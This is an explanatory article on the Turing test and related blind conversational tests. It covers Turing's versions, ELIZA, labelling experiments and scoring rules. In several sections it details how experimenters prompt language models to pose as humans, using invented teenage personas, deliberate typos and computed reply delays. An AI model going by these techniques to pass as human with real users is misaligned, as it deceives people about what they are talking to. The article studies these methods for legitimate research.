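# Blind conversational tests of machine intelligence and the expertise of their judges

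## The test Turing described and the judges he wanted

In a blind conversational test, someone exchanges typed messages with one or more hidden partners and then says which of them is a machine, or how well each of them did. The best-known example is the Turing test, named after the British mathematician Alan Turing, who described it in 1950 as the "imitation game". He had described a forerunner with chess in 1948, and he described a version with a jury in a 1952 radio discussion. People who run "the Turing test" today usually use either the 1950 or the 1952 version, sometimes without mentioning the other.

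In an invented example, Ruth, a retired bus driver, chats with two partners in separate windows on a screen. She knows that one is a person and the other a computer program, but not which is which. She asks both what they had for breakfast. The partner on the left answers, "Toast, burnt on one side." The one on the right answers, "Nothing yet, I overslept. You?" Ruth asks the left-hand partner how anyone burns toast on one side only, and it replies, "Grill. Forgot to turn it." After a few minutes, she decides that the left-hand partner is the human.

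Ruth is the interrogator, the person or program that asks the questions, and her hidden partners are the witnesses. She is also the judge, because she gives the verdict. A judge doesn't have to be the interrogator. If her brother reads a printout the next day and makes up his own mind, he is a judge too. With an interrogator, one human witness and one machine witness, this is a three-party test. If Ruth had talked to a single witness and had to say whether it was human, it would have been a two-party test. Her screen is similar to those in a 2008 contest described in *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue* (Shah and Warwick, 2016), where each judge had a split screen, five minutes and freedom to ask anything.

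### Chess between two rooms, 1948

Turing's earliest version of the test used chess instead of conversation. At the end of his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he proposed an experiment with a "paper machine", a set of written rules for choosing chess moves that a man carries out with pencil and paper, as a computer would. A and C are rather poor chess players, and B works the paper machine. B should be both a mathematician and a chess player so that he can work fairly fast. C plays a game against either A or the machine, with the moves passed between two rooms. Turing thought C might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he was playing. He had some grounds for this, as he reported having already done a less tidy form of the experiment.

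C is the judge and faces one opponent at a time, so this is a two-party test in the terms above. It is a very narrow one, because C receives only chess moves from the other room. Turing wanted C to know little about chess, but he set no condition on how much C should know about machines.

### A man, a woman and a machine, 1950

Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, attributes Turing's move away from chess to two of his critics, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the scholar Michael Polanyi. In the second half of 1949, they objected to the idea of machine intelligence, arguing that chess proved little because it followed rules and that a machine ought to show a command of human language. The game Turing described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) therefore consists of questions and answers.

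Turing's test starts as a game without a machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex and knows them only as X and Y. C has to say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make C answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help C. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman does little good because the man can type the same thing. In Turing's example, C asks about the length of X's hair, and the man replies that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. The players should type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter (a typewriter wired to another one) connecting the rooms, so that their tones of voice don't help C.

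Then Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. He was not clear about who plays B against the machine, though B is a man where he restates the question at length. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited Turing's papers, takes the contest to be computer against human, with the man-and-woman game as a baseline for comparison. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues followed that reading in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025) and ran both games.

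The interrogator may ask about almost anything. Turing's examples are a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and a sum. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the witness waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing does not remark on the error there, but he explains later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal it as a machine. Witnesses may brag about their strength or beauty, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration.

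Turing wrote very little about the interrogator. He used the word "average" only in his forecast of how often such a person would be fooled after five minutes. The paper also describes a game with one witness. Turing pointed out that the game without B is the viva voce, the oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it like a parrot. He used the examination as a comparison again in a radio talk in May 1951, this time with typewritten questions and answers.

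### A jury on the radio, 1952

In January 1952 Turing took part in a BBC discussion with Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who moderated. About 100,000 people listened, according to *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, an IEEE Spectrum article by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot.

Turing now replaced the lone interrogator with a jury. To pass, a machine must fool a "considerable" proportion of the jurors, though he did not specify a number. The jurors "should not be expert about machines". They also "aren't allowed to see the machine itself", because he said that would make their task too easy, so it stays in a far-away room and sends back typewritten answers. The jury judges many times, with one witness at a time, and sometimes the witness is a man. Turing included men so that a jury could not simply answer "machine" every time.

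Braithwaite asked whether the questions had to be sums, or whether he could ask the machine what it had had for breakfast. Turing said the jurors could ask anything and could also make statements. A juror could put it to the machine, as a barrister might to a witness, that it was only pretending to be a man. The machine was allowed to wait a little before answering, or to make spelling mistakes.

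Newman said that, if he had understood the test properly, the jury could not "go behind the scenes and criticise the method". Nobody in the discussion corrected him. But the words are Newman's, and he was discussing whether a machine deserves any credit for finding the right train by checking every one in a railway timetable. Turing's own condition rules out looking at the machine but does not mention reading its program.

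No sound recording of the broadcast survives, so the wording rests on a script. Copeland's printed transcript, which contains both conditions, comes from a BBC script with a note saying that nobody had checked it against the broadcast. The Turing Archive's file *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, at King's College, Cambridge, holds two copies of an undated typescript and gives the broadcast dates as 14 and 23 January. The missing check matters a little, because Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum that all four speakers departed from the original script before they went on air, Turing most of all. But by her account his biggest change was to a passage on learning by analogy, far from the one about the jury. Shah and Warwick quote the condition about experts from a separate printing, and Temtsin and colleagues, including Proudfoot, also quote it. There seems to be no good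 reason to doubt that Turing meant it.

### ELIZA and the large language model

No machine in 1952 could have kept up such a conversation. Experimenters have since tested two very different kinds of program as the witness.

The older is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote and explained in *ELIZA* (1966). The program scans a typed sentence from left to right for keywords, preferring those with a higher rank. A template attached to the keyword cuts the sentence into pieces, and a second rule reassembles some of the pieces with stock words around them. For example, in "It seems that you hate me", a template that looks for "you" followed later by "me" isolates the words between them, and the reply is "What makes you think I hate you". The program would treat any other verb the same way. When it finds no keyword, ELIZA produces an empty remark or returns to something said earlier.

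Weizenbaum had his program, ELIZA, play a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the doctor has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum wrote that the knowledge and insight a user senses behind ELIZA's replies are "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

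*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) takes the term "ELIZA effect" from Hofstadter (1995) and defines it as people's tendency to credit systems that use ordinary language with much more complicated processes and abilities than they deserve. Others extend the term to cover feelings and awareness. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) records Weizenbaum's astonishment that people both inside and outside his profession found empathy and personality in ELIZA. Such impressions can go far beyond what a system's workings justify. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which scores systems under rival views of what consciousness requires, gave ELIZA a starting probability of consciousness of one in six, which fell to 0.03 or lower under every view.

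Turing noticed the effect long before it was named. In 1948, as Gonçalves notes, he wrote that playing chess against a paper machine gives a definite feeling of facing something alive.

It is debatable whether ELIZA is a fair entrant in Turing's game. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum was building a platform for research into human-machine conversation and never set out to invent a chatbot. Weizenbaum called his experiment a striking form of Turing's test, but Gonçalves objects that Turing's text excludes any machine engineered specifically to pass. That reading seems too strict. Turing hoped for machines that learned, and in 1951 he called one way of rigging their education a gross form of cheating. But he also wrote of a machine "programmed for playing the game", and in 1952 he allowed it "all sorts of tricks".

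A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, composes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Engineers train it to do this on an enormous quantity of text, then adjust it towards the answers that people prefer. It has no list of keywords and no template. What it has learned is stored in billions of numerical weights, which its makers cannot simply read off as rules. In 1950 Turing wanted his test to admit machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they operated, because the method of building them had been largely experimental.

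By default, such a model tends to write like an assistant, so experimenters usually give it a persona prompt, which tells it to play a human character and write in a particular style. Temtsin and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, since superseded, that it was a student at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They also told it to keep its answers to two sentences and to make frequent human-like grammatical errors, similar to the spelling mistakes Turing had described.

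### Channel, blinding and expertise

Turing's 1952 rules contain three separate decisions. He restricted the conversation to typed text, which hides everything else about the witness, including its voice and hardware. He made the judge blind, meaning that nobody tells the judge which witness is the machine. And he wanted a lay judge, someone without special knowledge of how the machines work, partly because he thought that people who can explain a machine's behaviour are slow to see intelligence in it.

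An experimenter can keep any of these conditions and drop the others. ELIZA's users communicated by typing but were not blind, since they knew they were talking to a computer. An engineer who reads two unlabelled transcripts is blind and sees only text, but is not a lay judge. Someone who knows nothing about computing and chats with a robot across a table is a lay judge, but is not limited to text and is not blind unless the robot can pass for a person.

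The lay judge is the hardest of the three to define, because Turing never said what makes a person expert about machines. Temtsin and colleagues took him to mean that judges should have no AI expertise and no prior knowledge of the imitation game, and they kept everyone from the computer science and philosophy departments out of the game with the computer. Copeland would also exclude experts about minds. He cites the 1952 condition and the poor chess player of 1948 as signs that Turing was happy to do without experts.

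The two cases differ somewhat, though, because C was weak at chess, the subject of the contest, while the jury was to lack expertise in how the contestant worked. A doctor who knows nothing about software is a lay judge by the 1952 rule. If the questions are about medicine, she is also a subject expert, someone who knows the field in which the witness has to answer. Turing's jury could include her, whereas the 1948 chess experiment would have excluded a strong player.

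## What the text channel and blinding remove

The text channel hides what a witness's presence would reveal, such as a body, a voice or a location, while blinding hides which witness is the machine. A test can use either control without the other.

Blinding works only as long as the channel doesn't reveal which partner is the machine. Suppose that Ruth, the invented bus driver, had telephoned her two partners instead of typing, and that one of them spoke with a synthetic voice. She could have listened for breathing, background noise and oddly placed stress. If the synthetic voice were poor enough, she would have identified the machine within seconds, even though nobody had told her which partner it was.

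A judge who has to pick out the machine obviously needs to be blinded, because telling her which witness it is would give her the answer. The need for blinding is less obvious when she has to grade how well each witness did. A doctor marking two pieces of medical advice, for example, might think she can mark them fairly whoever wrote them. Several recent experiments are relevant here because they kept the text the same and changed only the label saying who wrote it.

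### The same words under two labels

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, nine studies in which a total of 6,282 people described emotional situations and received replies written by an AI. People who believed the reply came from a human rated it as more empathic and supportive than people who believed it came from an AI. In the first study, everyone waited 60 seconds for the reply, so its speed could not reveal that an AI had written it.

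Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, gives the original study's effect as a Cohen's d of 0.34, meaning that the two groups' average ratings were about a third of a standard deviation apart. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Zhao repeated the study as a class project, with 272 participants and a different language model, and got 0.47.

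Those participants all read different replies, because the AI was answering their own stories. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) used fixed texts and varied both the true author and the label. It took 65 patients' questions from a Reddit forum, each with one answer by a physician and one by ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 people read one question with one answer and rated the answer's empathy from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's answers averaged 3.65 when readers thought a physician had written them and 3.30 when they thought a chatbot had. The physicians' answers averaged 2.58 under the physician label and 2.33 under the chatbot label. The label changed the ratings by about 0.3 points, and the text changed them by about 1 point.

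This comparison may be biased. The researchers kept only people who could correctly name the supposed author, which left 978 who had seen the physician label and 476 who had seen the chatbot label. If the groups started out roughly equal in size, many more people were excluded from the chatbot group, and those who remained in each group may have differed in more than the label they saw.

A label can also change the conversation itself. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 334 students take turns with a partner answering personal questions, such as one about their most treasured memory. Humans or a language model had written the partner's answers in advance. About half the students believed that they were talking to an AI, and about half of those were right. The students who were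 right had a text channel without blinding. On a nine-step scale of closeness, students rated partners labelled human 4.17 on average and partners labelled AI 3.72, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Participants also wrote about 8% less to the supposed AI. This did not affect the replies, which were fixed in this experiment. In a live test it could, because an interrogator who makes less effort collects less evidence. Having a blind judge read the transcript afterwards would not make up for the questions the interrogator didn't ask.

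Programs that act as judges need blinding too, perhaps more than people do. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, took 30 of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retell one anecdote in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a rival version of each. Judges then chose the passage that better matched the intended style. Without authorship labels, the 556 people chose the AI's passage 55.3% of the time, compared with 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped ones. Thirteen language models judged the same pairs and chose the AI's passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped ones. Swapping the correct labels therefore raised the AI's share by about 14 percentage points among the people and 34 among the models.

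The human label gave Queneau's name, so some of the bias could be respect for a famous writer. The models were just as biased when the labels were only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". Haverals and Martin did not repeat that check with people.

Other experiments found that the label had little or no effect. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, showed people relationship advice by humans and by GPT-4, and the label had no significant effect among 641 participants. They suspected that the label had been too easy to miss, since 288 of the original 931 participants failed a question about their instructions. In a second experiment, they put the label and an icon on every page. The 500 participants rated advice labelled as human higher for quality (d = 0.26) and for sharing the reader's emotions (d = 0.21), but their ratings of two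 other kinds of empathy did not differ significantly. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect on ratings of short fiction, although its design could easily have missed a small one.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, political messages shifted opinions by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. The shift differed by only about 1 point between the AI label and the human label, which was not statistically significant. Missed labels can't explain this result, because 94.6% of the people who saw an AI label believed the label.

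Labels may matter most when people are in effect judging the author, which would explain most of these results. Empathy and closeness are partly beliefs about the author, whereas a good argument can change someone's mind regardless of who made it. The Queneau experiment fits this explanation less well because style is a property of the text. But its judges saw two labelled passages side by side, which probably made the labels hard to ignore.

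The effect of a label is real but often modest, and the words themselves can matter more. It's still a good reason for blinding, because a judge who knows the label gives a mark that reflects both the words and the label. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review in Current Directions in Psychological Science, reports that people rate an AI's language as more empathic than human language, but rate language as less empathic when they think an AI produced it.

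Removing the label does not stop people from guessing who wrote a message. In the experiment on political messages, 39% of participants who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Rubin and colleagues also found that people who suspected that an AI had helped with a supposedly human reply rated that reply lower, even though nobody had suggested this to them. A judge who guesses the author from a message's layout is no longer effectively blind.

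### What leaks through typed text

Ordinary chatbot text has many such clues. Ruben and colleagues had eleven research assistants code the medical answers without knowing who had written them or that a chatbot was involved. They found ChatGPT's answers far more structured than the physicians' (d = 1.38) and the physicians' far more hurried (d = 1.82). Neither difference has much to do with the quality of the medicine, but a judge who knew the pattern could use it to tell which answers came from ChatGPT.

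Judges rely on linguistic style as evidence. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran five-minute three-party tests and asked interrogators to explain their verdicts. Linguistic style was the most common type of reason, at 27%. One example was that a witness "had a typo".

Jones and Bergen dealt with some cues by imposing the same rules on every witness. Nobody could send more than 300 characters at once, send two messages in a row or paste text into the chat. Between two and five seconds into each wait, an animation showed the witness "typing", whether the witness was a person or a program and whether or not anyone had started to type.

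To remove other cues, the experimenters made the model imitate a person. They prompted it to act as a rather introverted 19-year-old who likes video games. It was never to end a sentence with a full stop or use an apostrophe in a contraction, and it was to keep most replies under five words. It was to use slang, but not in every other word, and to avoid characters that are awkward to type on a normal keyboard.

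A language model learns nothing new after its training ends, so a question about last week's news could also expose it. Jones and Bergen put recent headlines, a name, a city and the local time into the prompt, and told the model to guess if asked about the weather. For participants recruited online, the software favoured cities where people were likely to be awake. It gave a time zone a weight of 0.7 when the local time was between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., and 0.1 when it was between 2 and 5 a.m.

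A rule that applies to every witness is safer than imitation because it removes the cue whatever the witness is like. Imitation depends on the designer's idea of how people write, and it can overshoot. If judges believe that only people make typing errors, a machine that makes them on purpose may look more human than a person who types carefully. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since superseded, won about twice as often with the persona prompt as without it. But the prompt gave the model a personality as well as a style, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from leaving out full stops.

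An interrogator might identify the human witness from cues unrelated to the machine, such as a friend's way of writing. Temtsin and colleagues put the interrogator and the human witness in separate rooms, connected only by the university network, but their booking system could not stop friends from choosing the same slot. An experimenter therefore asked participants in the waiting areas beforehand whether they knew one another, and excluded the trial if they did.

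Kleinert and colleagues had to make stored answers look like a live conversation. Students first spent 50 seconds in a virtual waiting room during a fake search for a partner. They could take part only between 4 and 9 p.m., when somebody else could plausibly be online. After five of their eight answers, they had to wait a random 3 to 10 seconds, as if the partner were still writing. In the first of the two studies, the researchers excluded only six of 359 participants for doubting that the exchange was live.

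### How long a reply should take

Speed is the most obvious sign of a machine, since a language model can produce a paragraph before a person has finished reading the question. Temtsin and colleagues used a prompt that told the model to "make a time delay before an answer". But a model only composes the text, so such an instruction has no effect unless the software that sends the text also waits.

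Jones and Bergen calculated the delay in software, with this formula:

delay in seconds = 1 + 0.3 × (characters in the reply) + 0.03 × (characters in the message it answers) + a random pause

The 1 is the minimum delay. The second term simulates typing at about 40 words a minute, assuming five characters per word. The third simulates reading at ten times that speed, and the random pause simulates thinking.

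For a 30-character reply to a 60-character message, the 1-second minimum, 9 seconds for typing (0.3 × 30) and 1.8 seconds for reading (0.03 × 60) add up to 11.8 seconds, not counting the pause.

The pause comes from a gamma distribution, which produces mostly short values and a few long ones. Jones and Bergen give its two parameters as 2.5 and 0.25 but don't specify whether the second is a scale or a rate. If it is a scale, the average pause is 2.5 × 0.25, or about 0.6 seconds, and the whole delay is about 12.4 seconds. If it is a rate, the average pause is 2.5 ÷ 0.25 = 10 seconds, and the whole delay is nearly 22 seconds. A scale is more likely, because they built their site in Python, whose usual gamma functions take a scale.

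The software also varies the typing and reading speeds slightly, drawing them for each message from normal distributions centred on 0.3 and 0.03, with standard deviations a tenth as large. On the likelier reading of the pause, the delay in this example has a standard deviation of about one second, so most such replies would arrive after 10 to 14 seconds. Without this variation, an interrogator who timed the replies could have noticed that equally long replies to equally long messages always took the same time.

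The formula makes long replies slow. A full 300-character answer to the same message would take about 93 seconds, nearly a third of the game. This delay is a good reason for the prompt to ask for very short messages, besides matching how teenagers write.

The formula also ignores how hard the question is. Turing's witness took about thirty seconds to do its sum, but under this formula the six-digit answer would arrive in about four. A correct answer at that speed would reveal the model as a machine, so the persona has to compensate by being a teenager who doesn't know very much.

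### Too narrow or too revealing

Two cognitive scientists have objected to even a well-masked text channel, Stevan Harnad because he thought it hides too much and Robert French because he thought it hides too little.

In 1989 Harnad proposed the Total Turing Test. To pass it, a machine must do everything a person can do in the world of objects and people, so well that people can't tell the difference. This requires a robot. Harnad worried that a program limited to text might only be rearranging symbols, with no way of its own to connect them to the things they stand for. It might discuss apples fluently but be unable to pick one out of a bowl, and no typed conversation would test that directly.

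According to Temtsin and colleagues, the organisers of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest held from 1991 to 2019, had a similar worry. Some programs had become better at the game without showing any capacity for thinking, and the organisers believed a computer would need sensory experience of the world to do well. They therefore changed the requirement for the gold medal from the ordinary test to a version of Harnad's.

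French objected in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that an interrogator can use typed questions to reach associations that people build up, mostly without noticing, over years of living in a human body and culture. He called these questions subcognitive. For example, the interrogator might ask for ratings of "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear and for a glamorous film star, or of dry leaves as a hiding place. Before the test, she puts such questions to a sample of people and records their ratings. During the test, she asks both witnesses the same questions and picks as human the one whose ratings are closer to the sample's.

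French also suggested measuring how quickly the witnesses recognise words. People identify "butter" as a word slightly faster if they have just seen "bread", and a machine without the same associations would not show the same pattern. A very intelligent machine with a different history would fail both kinds of test, although neither has much to do with intelligence.

So Harnad and French disagreed on a factual question, how much a witness's typing reveals about its bodily life. In *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000), French argued that a harder test that included bodies was unnecessary because the ordinary test already detected physical differences.

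Turing's 1950 paper partly answers Harnad's kind of objection. He thought typed questions had the advantage of separating a person's physical abilities from the intellectual ones, and he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. He also cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, as proof that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate somehow. But Keller could touch and handle things, so her case suggests only that a mind can do without sight and hearing, not without all contact with the world.

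The Total Turing Test also makes blinding much harder. Harnad cared about what the machine can do, not what it looks like, but a judge who meets it in person sees both. Unless engineers can build a convincing human body, she will know the robot is a machine as soon as she sees it.

Turing also anticipated French's objection. He conceded that a machine might think very differently from us and do badly in the game for that reason, but said this need not trouble anyone if a machine did well. French agreed that a pass would be good evidence of intelligence, but argued that the test is useless in practice because only something that had lived a human life would ever pass it.

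Later work has mostly gone against that prediction. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), the computer scientist Peter Turney argued that a program could give human-like answers to French's rating questions by using statistics on which words occur near each other in a very large collection of text. Large language models learn far more from text than Turney's program did. People write constantly about teddy bears, film stars and piles of leaves, so models can learn from text the traces of bodily life that French expected machines to lack. In the tests by Jones and Bergen, questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to identify the machine. However, their interrogators had not collected ratings from a sample of people beforehand, so French may still be right about an interrogator who had.

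Organisers who think such evidence is unfair can remove some of it. The test with "bread" and "butter" depends on differences of a fraction of a second, which an artificial delay hides. The delay would not affect the rating questions, which need only words. French did not think any rule could ban them, since ordinary questions draw on the same associations.

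## How a pass is scored

Experimenters use one of three rules to decide whether the judges' verdicts amount to a pass. Under one, a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges after five minutes. Under another, which Copeland finds in Turing's 1950 paper, interrogators must do no better against the machine than they do against a man imitating a woman. Jones and Bergen (2026) used a third rule in their five-minute experiments, published as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. A machine passed if interrogators did no better than guessing, which would be right half the time.

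### A forecast mistaken for a pass mark

The 30% figure comes from a forecast in Turing's 1950 paper. He believed that by about 2000, programmers would make computers play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. When he described the test itself, he gave no percentage, only a comparison with the game between a man and a woman.

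The figure would also make a strange criterion, because interrogators who are right 70% of the time can usually tell the machine from the human, which a passing machine is supposed to prevent. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber pointed out in *No the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) that Turing was predicting success at a much easier test than his own. Shieber thought ELIZA had arguably fulfilled the prediction decades early.

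Copeland also argues, in HuffPost UK's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*, that Turing can't have thought fooling 30% of interrogators in 2000 would count as a pass, because he did not expect a machine to pass before about 2050. This argument is a little weaker than it looks, because the later date comes from the 1952 broadcast, where Turing was discussing a jury, and he may have become more pessimistic in the two years after his 1950 paper. But the wording of that paper is enough to show that he did not mean the 30% figure as a pass mark.

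Copeland and Shieber were responding to an announcement about Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that plays a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah had tested it at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014 and declared it the first machine to pass. In *Can machines think?*, Warwick and Shah (2015) state that a machine passes if judges wrongly identify it in more than 30% of five-minute conversations. Goostman scored 10 out of 30, or 33%. According to the event's blog, *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, it had scored 25% in 2008 and 29.17% in 2012. If one more judge had identified it correctly in 2014, it would have scored exactly 30%, which is not a pass under this rule.

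It also matters what the organisers counted as a wrong identification. Each judge talked to Goostman and a human at the same time, then marked each of them as human, machine or "unsure". Warwick and Shah describe the verdicts in enough detail to score the same 30 games in four ways:

| What counts as fooling the judge | Judges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Calling Goostman human and the human a machine | 2 | 7% |
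| Calling Goostman human | 6 | 20% |
| Calling Goostman human, or being unsure about it | 10 | 33% |
| Any mistake or doubt about either witness | 13 | 43% |

Warwick and Shah chose 33%, which they regarded as the strict figure, over 43%. But four of the ten judges they counted as fooled had only said they were unsure.

None of these is a win rate, because the judges didn't have to choose between the two witnesses. Three judges marked Goostman as more human than the human witness, 20 marked the human higher and seven marked both the same. Splitting those seven evenly gives a rough estimate of about 22% for Goostman's win rate, almost the same as ELIZA's 23% with Jones and Bergen's interrogators.

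Critics also objected to the persona, since a boy writing in a foreign language has an excuse for bad grammar and for not knowing things. Shieber recalled a joke by John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", about an earlier program that imitated a paranoid patient. McCarthy said he had a cheaper one that imitated an autistic child. It needed only an electric typewriter, which sat and hummed no matter what anyone typed.

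Warwick and Shah replied that a machine needs some character to imitate human conversation, and that Goostman did not explain its character in most of the ten conversations. The persona probably still helped, since four of the six judges who called Goostman human thought they were talking to someone whose first language wasn't English.

The conversations were also short. Luke Hunsberger, a computer scientist and one of the judges, told Shieber that the five minutes covered both conversations and that replies were often slow. He estimated that a judge might get only four or five exchanges with each witness. Turing's "five minutes" comes from his forecast of how well machines would do, not from his description of the test.

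### The man's score and the guesser's score

Copeland's rule follows Turing's wording most closely. It compares one impostor with another and requires a second set of games with a man and a woman as the witnesses.

The pass mark then depends on how well men imitate women. Suppose interrogators spot the man in 80 games out of 100. A computer they spot in 75 would pass, even though they can usually tell it from a human. If the men were better actors and interrogators spotted them in only 50 games, the same computer would fail.

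When Temtsin and colleagues ran the man-and-woman game, interrogators were right in 16 of 37 games, or 43%. This was not significantly different from 50%, so they suggested that later experimenters could skip these games and use 50% instead. But with only 37 games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 59%, so the result is compatible with 50% but only weak evidence for it.

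A better argument for 50% doesn't depend on anyone's acting. If an interrogator has to say which of two witnesses is the human, and nothing in the conversations separates them, she will be right half the time on average, however clever or careless she is.

### Judges who call everyone human

The argument works only if Ruth, the invented bus driver, has to choose between two partners. Suppose she is so trusting that she thinks everybody is human. In ten two-party games against ELIZA, she would call it human ten times. In a three-party test, she knows that exactly one of her partners is human, so if both seem human she has to guess, and the machine wins about five games out of ten.

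The Royal Society tests had three parties but lacked this protection, because the score sheet let judges give both witnesses the same mark. Warwick and Shah (2016) say in *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities* that the organisers told every judge that one witness was human and the other a machine, and had them confirm by email that they understood. Even so, four of the six judges who called Goostman human said the same of the real human.

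In a two-party test, the score a machine gets from a judge who guesses depends on how often she says "human". If she says it 80% of the time, the machine scores 80%, so 50% has no special status. The Loebner Prize nevertheless offered a silver medal and $25,000 to any program that convinced half the jury it was human, while the contest still used two-party tests.

A two-party score should therefore be compared with the rate at which the same judges call real people human. In an earlier two-party experiment by Jones and Bergen, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, which was a pass by the 50% rule. But as Temtsin and colleagues note, judges recognised the real humans as human 67% of the time, so GPT-4 fell 13 percentage points short of the people it was imitating.

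### The confederate effect

Real people score below 100% because judges sometimes mistake them for machines. Researchers call this mistake the confederate effect, after the hidden humans in these contests, who are known as confederates.

After asking both partners conversational questions, one judge at the Royal Society mistook a chatbot called Elbot for a human and the human for a machine. Elbot had said it was "honored to be greeted by a human" and later asked whether it could become more human by learning to love. The human, asked what jam would come in if the world ran out of glass, had replied that there were Bob Marley records with jam in. Five of the 30 judges also mistook the human they compared with Goostman for a machine.

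In a three-party test with a forced choice, every win for the machine is also a case of the confederate effect, because a judge who picks the machine as the human must also take the human for a machine. The machine can therefore win because it is convincing or because the human is dull. In Turing's game, the human is supposed to help the interrogator. But the organisers at the Royal Society asked their hidden humans only to be themselves, without revealing who they were, and offered no reward for being recognised as human.

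This makes it harder to interpret a win rate well above 50%, such as the 73% that GPT-4.5 achieved with a persona prompt. Interrogators who choose the machine at that rate are noticing a difference between the witnesses and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-4.5 passed easily if a pass means interrogators do no better than chance, but it didn't pass if that means nobody can tell the witnesses apart. Jones and Bergen defend the result by pointing out that people differ too, and that some would regularly beat others in a contest to seem human. They add that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if given the same persona to play.

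### Passing because nobody found a difference

A score near 50% may mean that interrogators can't tell the machine from a person, but it may also mean that the experiment was careless. Bored interrogators who click at random will be right about half the time against any machine.

Small experiments make this worse. Researchers usually say that a machine has passed if its win rate is "not significantly below" 50%, meaning that luck could reasonably explain the shortfall. Luck can explain a larger shortfall when there are fewer games, so a machine can pass because the experiment was small. Among the online workers in Jones and Bergen's experiments, GPT-4.5 without its persona won 32 of 76 games, or 42%. That was not significantly below 50% (p = 0.09), so Jones and Bergen describe it as indistinguishable from humans in that group. At the same win rate over 254 games, the number GPT-4.5 played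 with its persona, the shortfall would have been clearly significant (p of about 0.006).

One remedy is to include a machine that attentive interrogators should catch. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA, which won 31 of its 133 games. Its win rate was significantly below 50% among both the students and the online workers, so the interrogators can't all have been guessing.

ELIZA's score also gives a limit on how much guessing there was. Suppose that interrogators guess in a share *g* of games and pick the machine at a rate *a* in the rest. The machine's overall win rate is then:

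win rate = 0.5 × *g* + (1 − *g*) × *a*

If attentive interrogators never picked ELIZA, *a* is zero and all of its 23% came from guesses, which makes *g* about 47%, the most this simple model allows. The real figure was probably lower, because some interrogators had reasons for picking ELIZA; one thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

Even random guessing in 47% of games would not make a poor machine successful. If attentive interrogators picked a machine in only 30% of games, the guesses would raise its overall win rate to about 39%, which is easy to distinguish from 50% in an experiment with 250 games. Guessing moves win rates towards 50% but cannot move them past it, so inattention doesn't explain GPT-4.5's 73%.

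ELIZA is a crude control, however, because interrogators who can spot a program from the 1960s may still miss a subtle difference between a person and a modern language model. A machine of middling quality is a stricter check, and Jones and Bergen tested two, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1, both without their personas. The students identified both machines significantly more often than chance, but the online workers did not do so for either. This is a reason to trust the students' verdicts more when a machine scores close to 50%.

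Equivalence testing, a method that drug researchers use to show that two medicines work equally well, deals with the problem more directly. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would still be too small to matter. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the machine's true win rate would have to lie between 40% and 60%. The researcher starts by assuming that it lies outside this range, and has to rule out both a lower rate and a higher one. This usually means checking that a 90% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate, lies entirely between 40% and 60%. A small or careless experiment gives a wide interval and fails the test, so the experimenter no longer benefits from weak evidence.

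If a pass requires only that interrogators do no better than chance, the researcher can ignore the upper limit and use a non-inferiority test, which checks that the win rate is not below 40%. The margin in either test is a matter of judgement, and a researcher who chooses it after seeing the results can make almost any machine pass.

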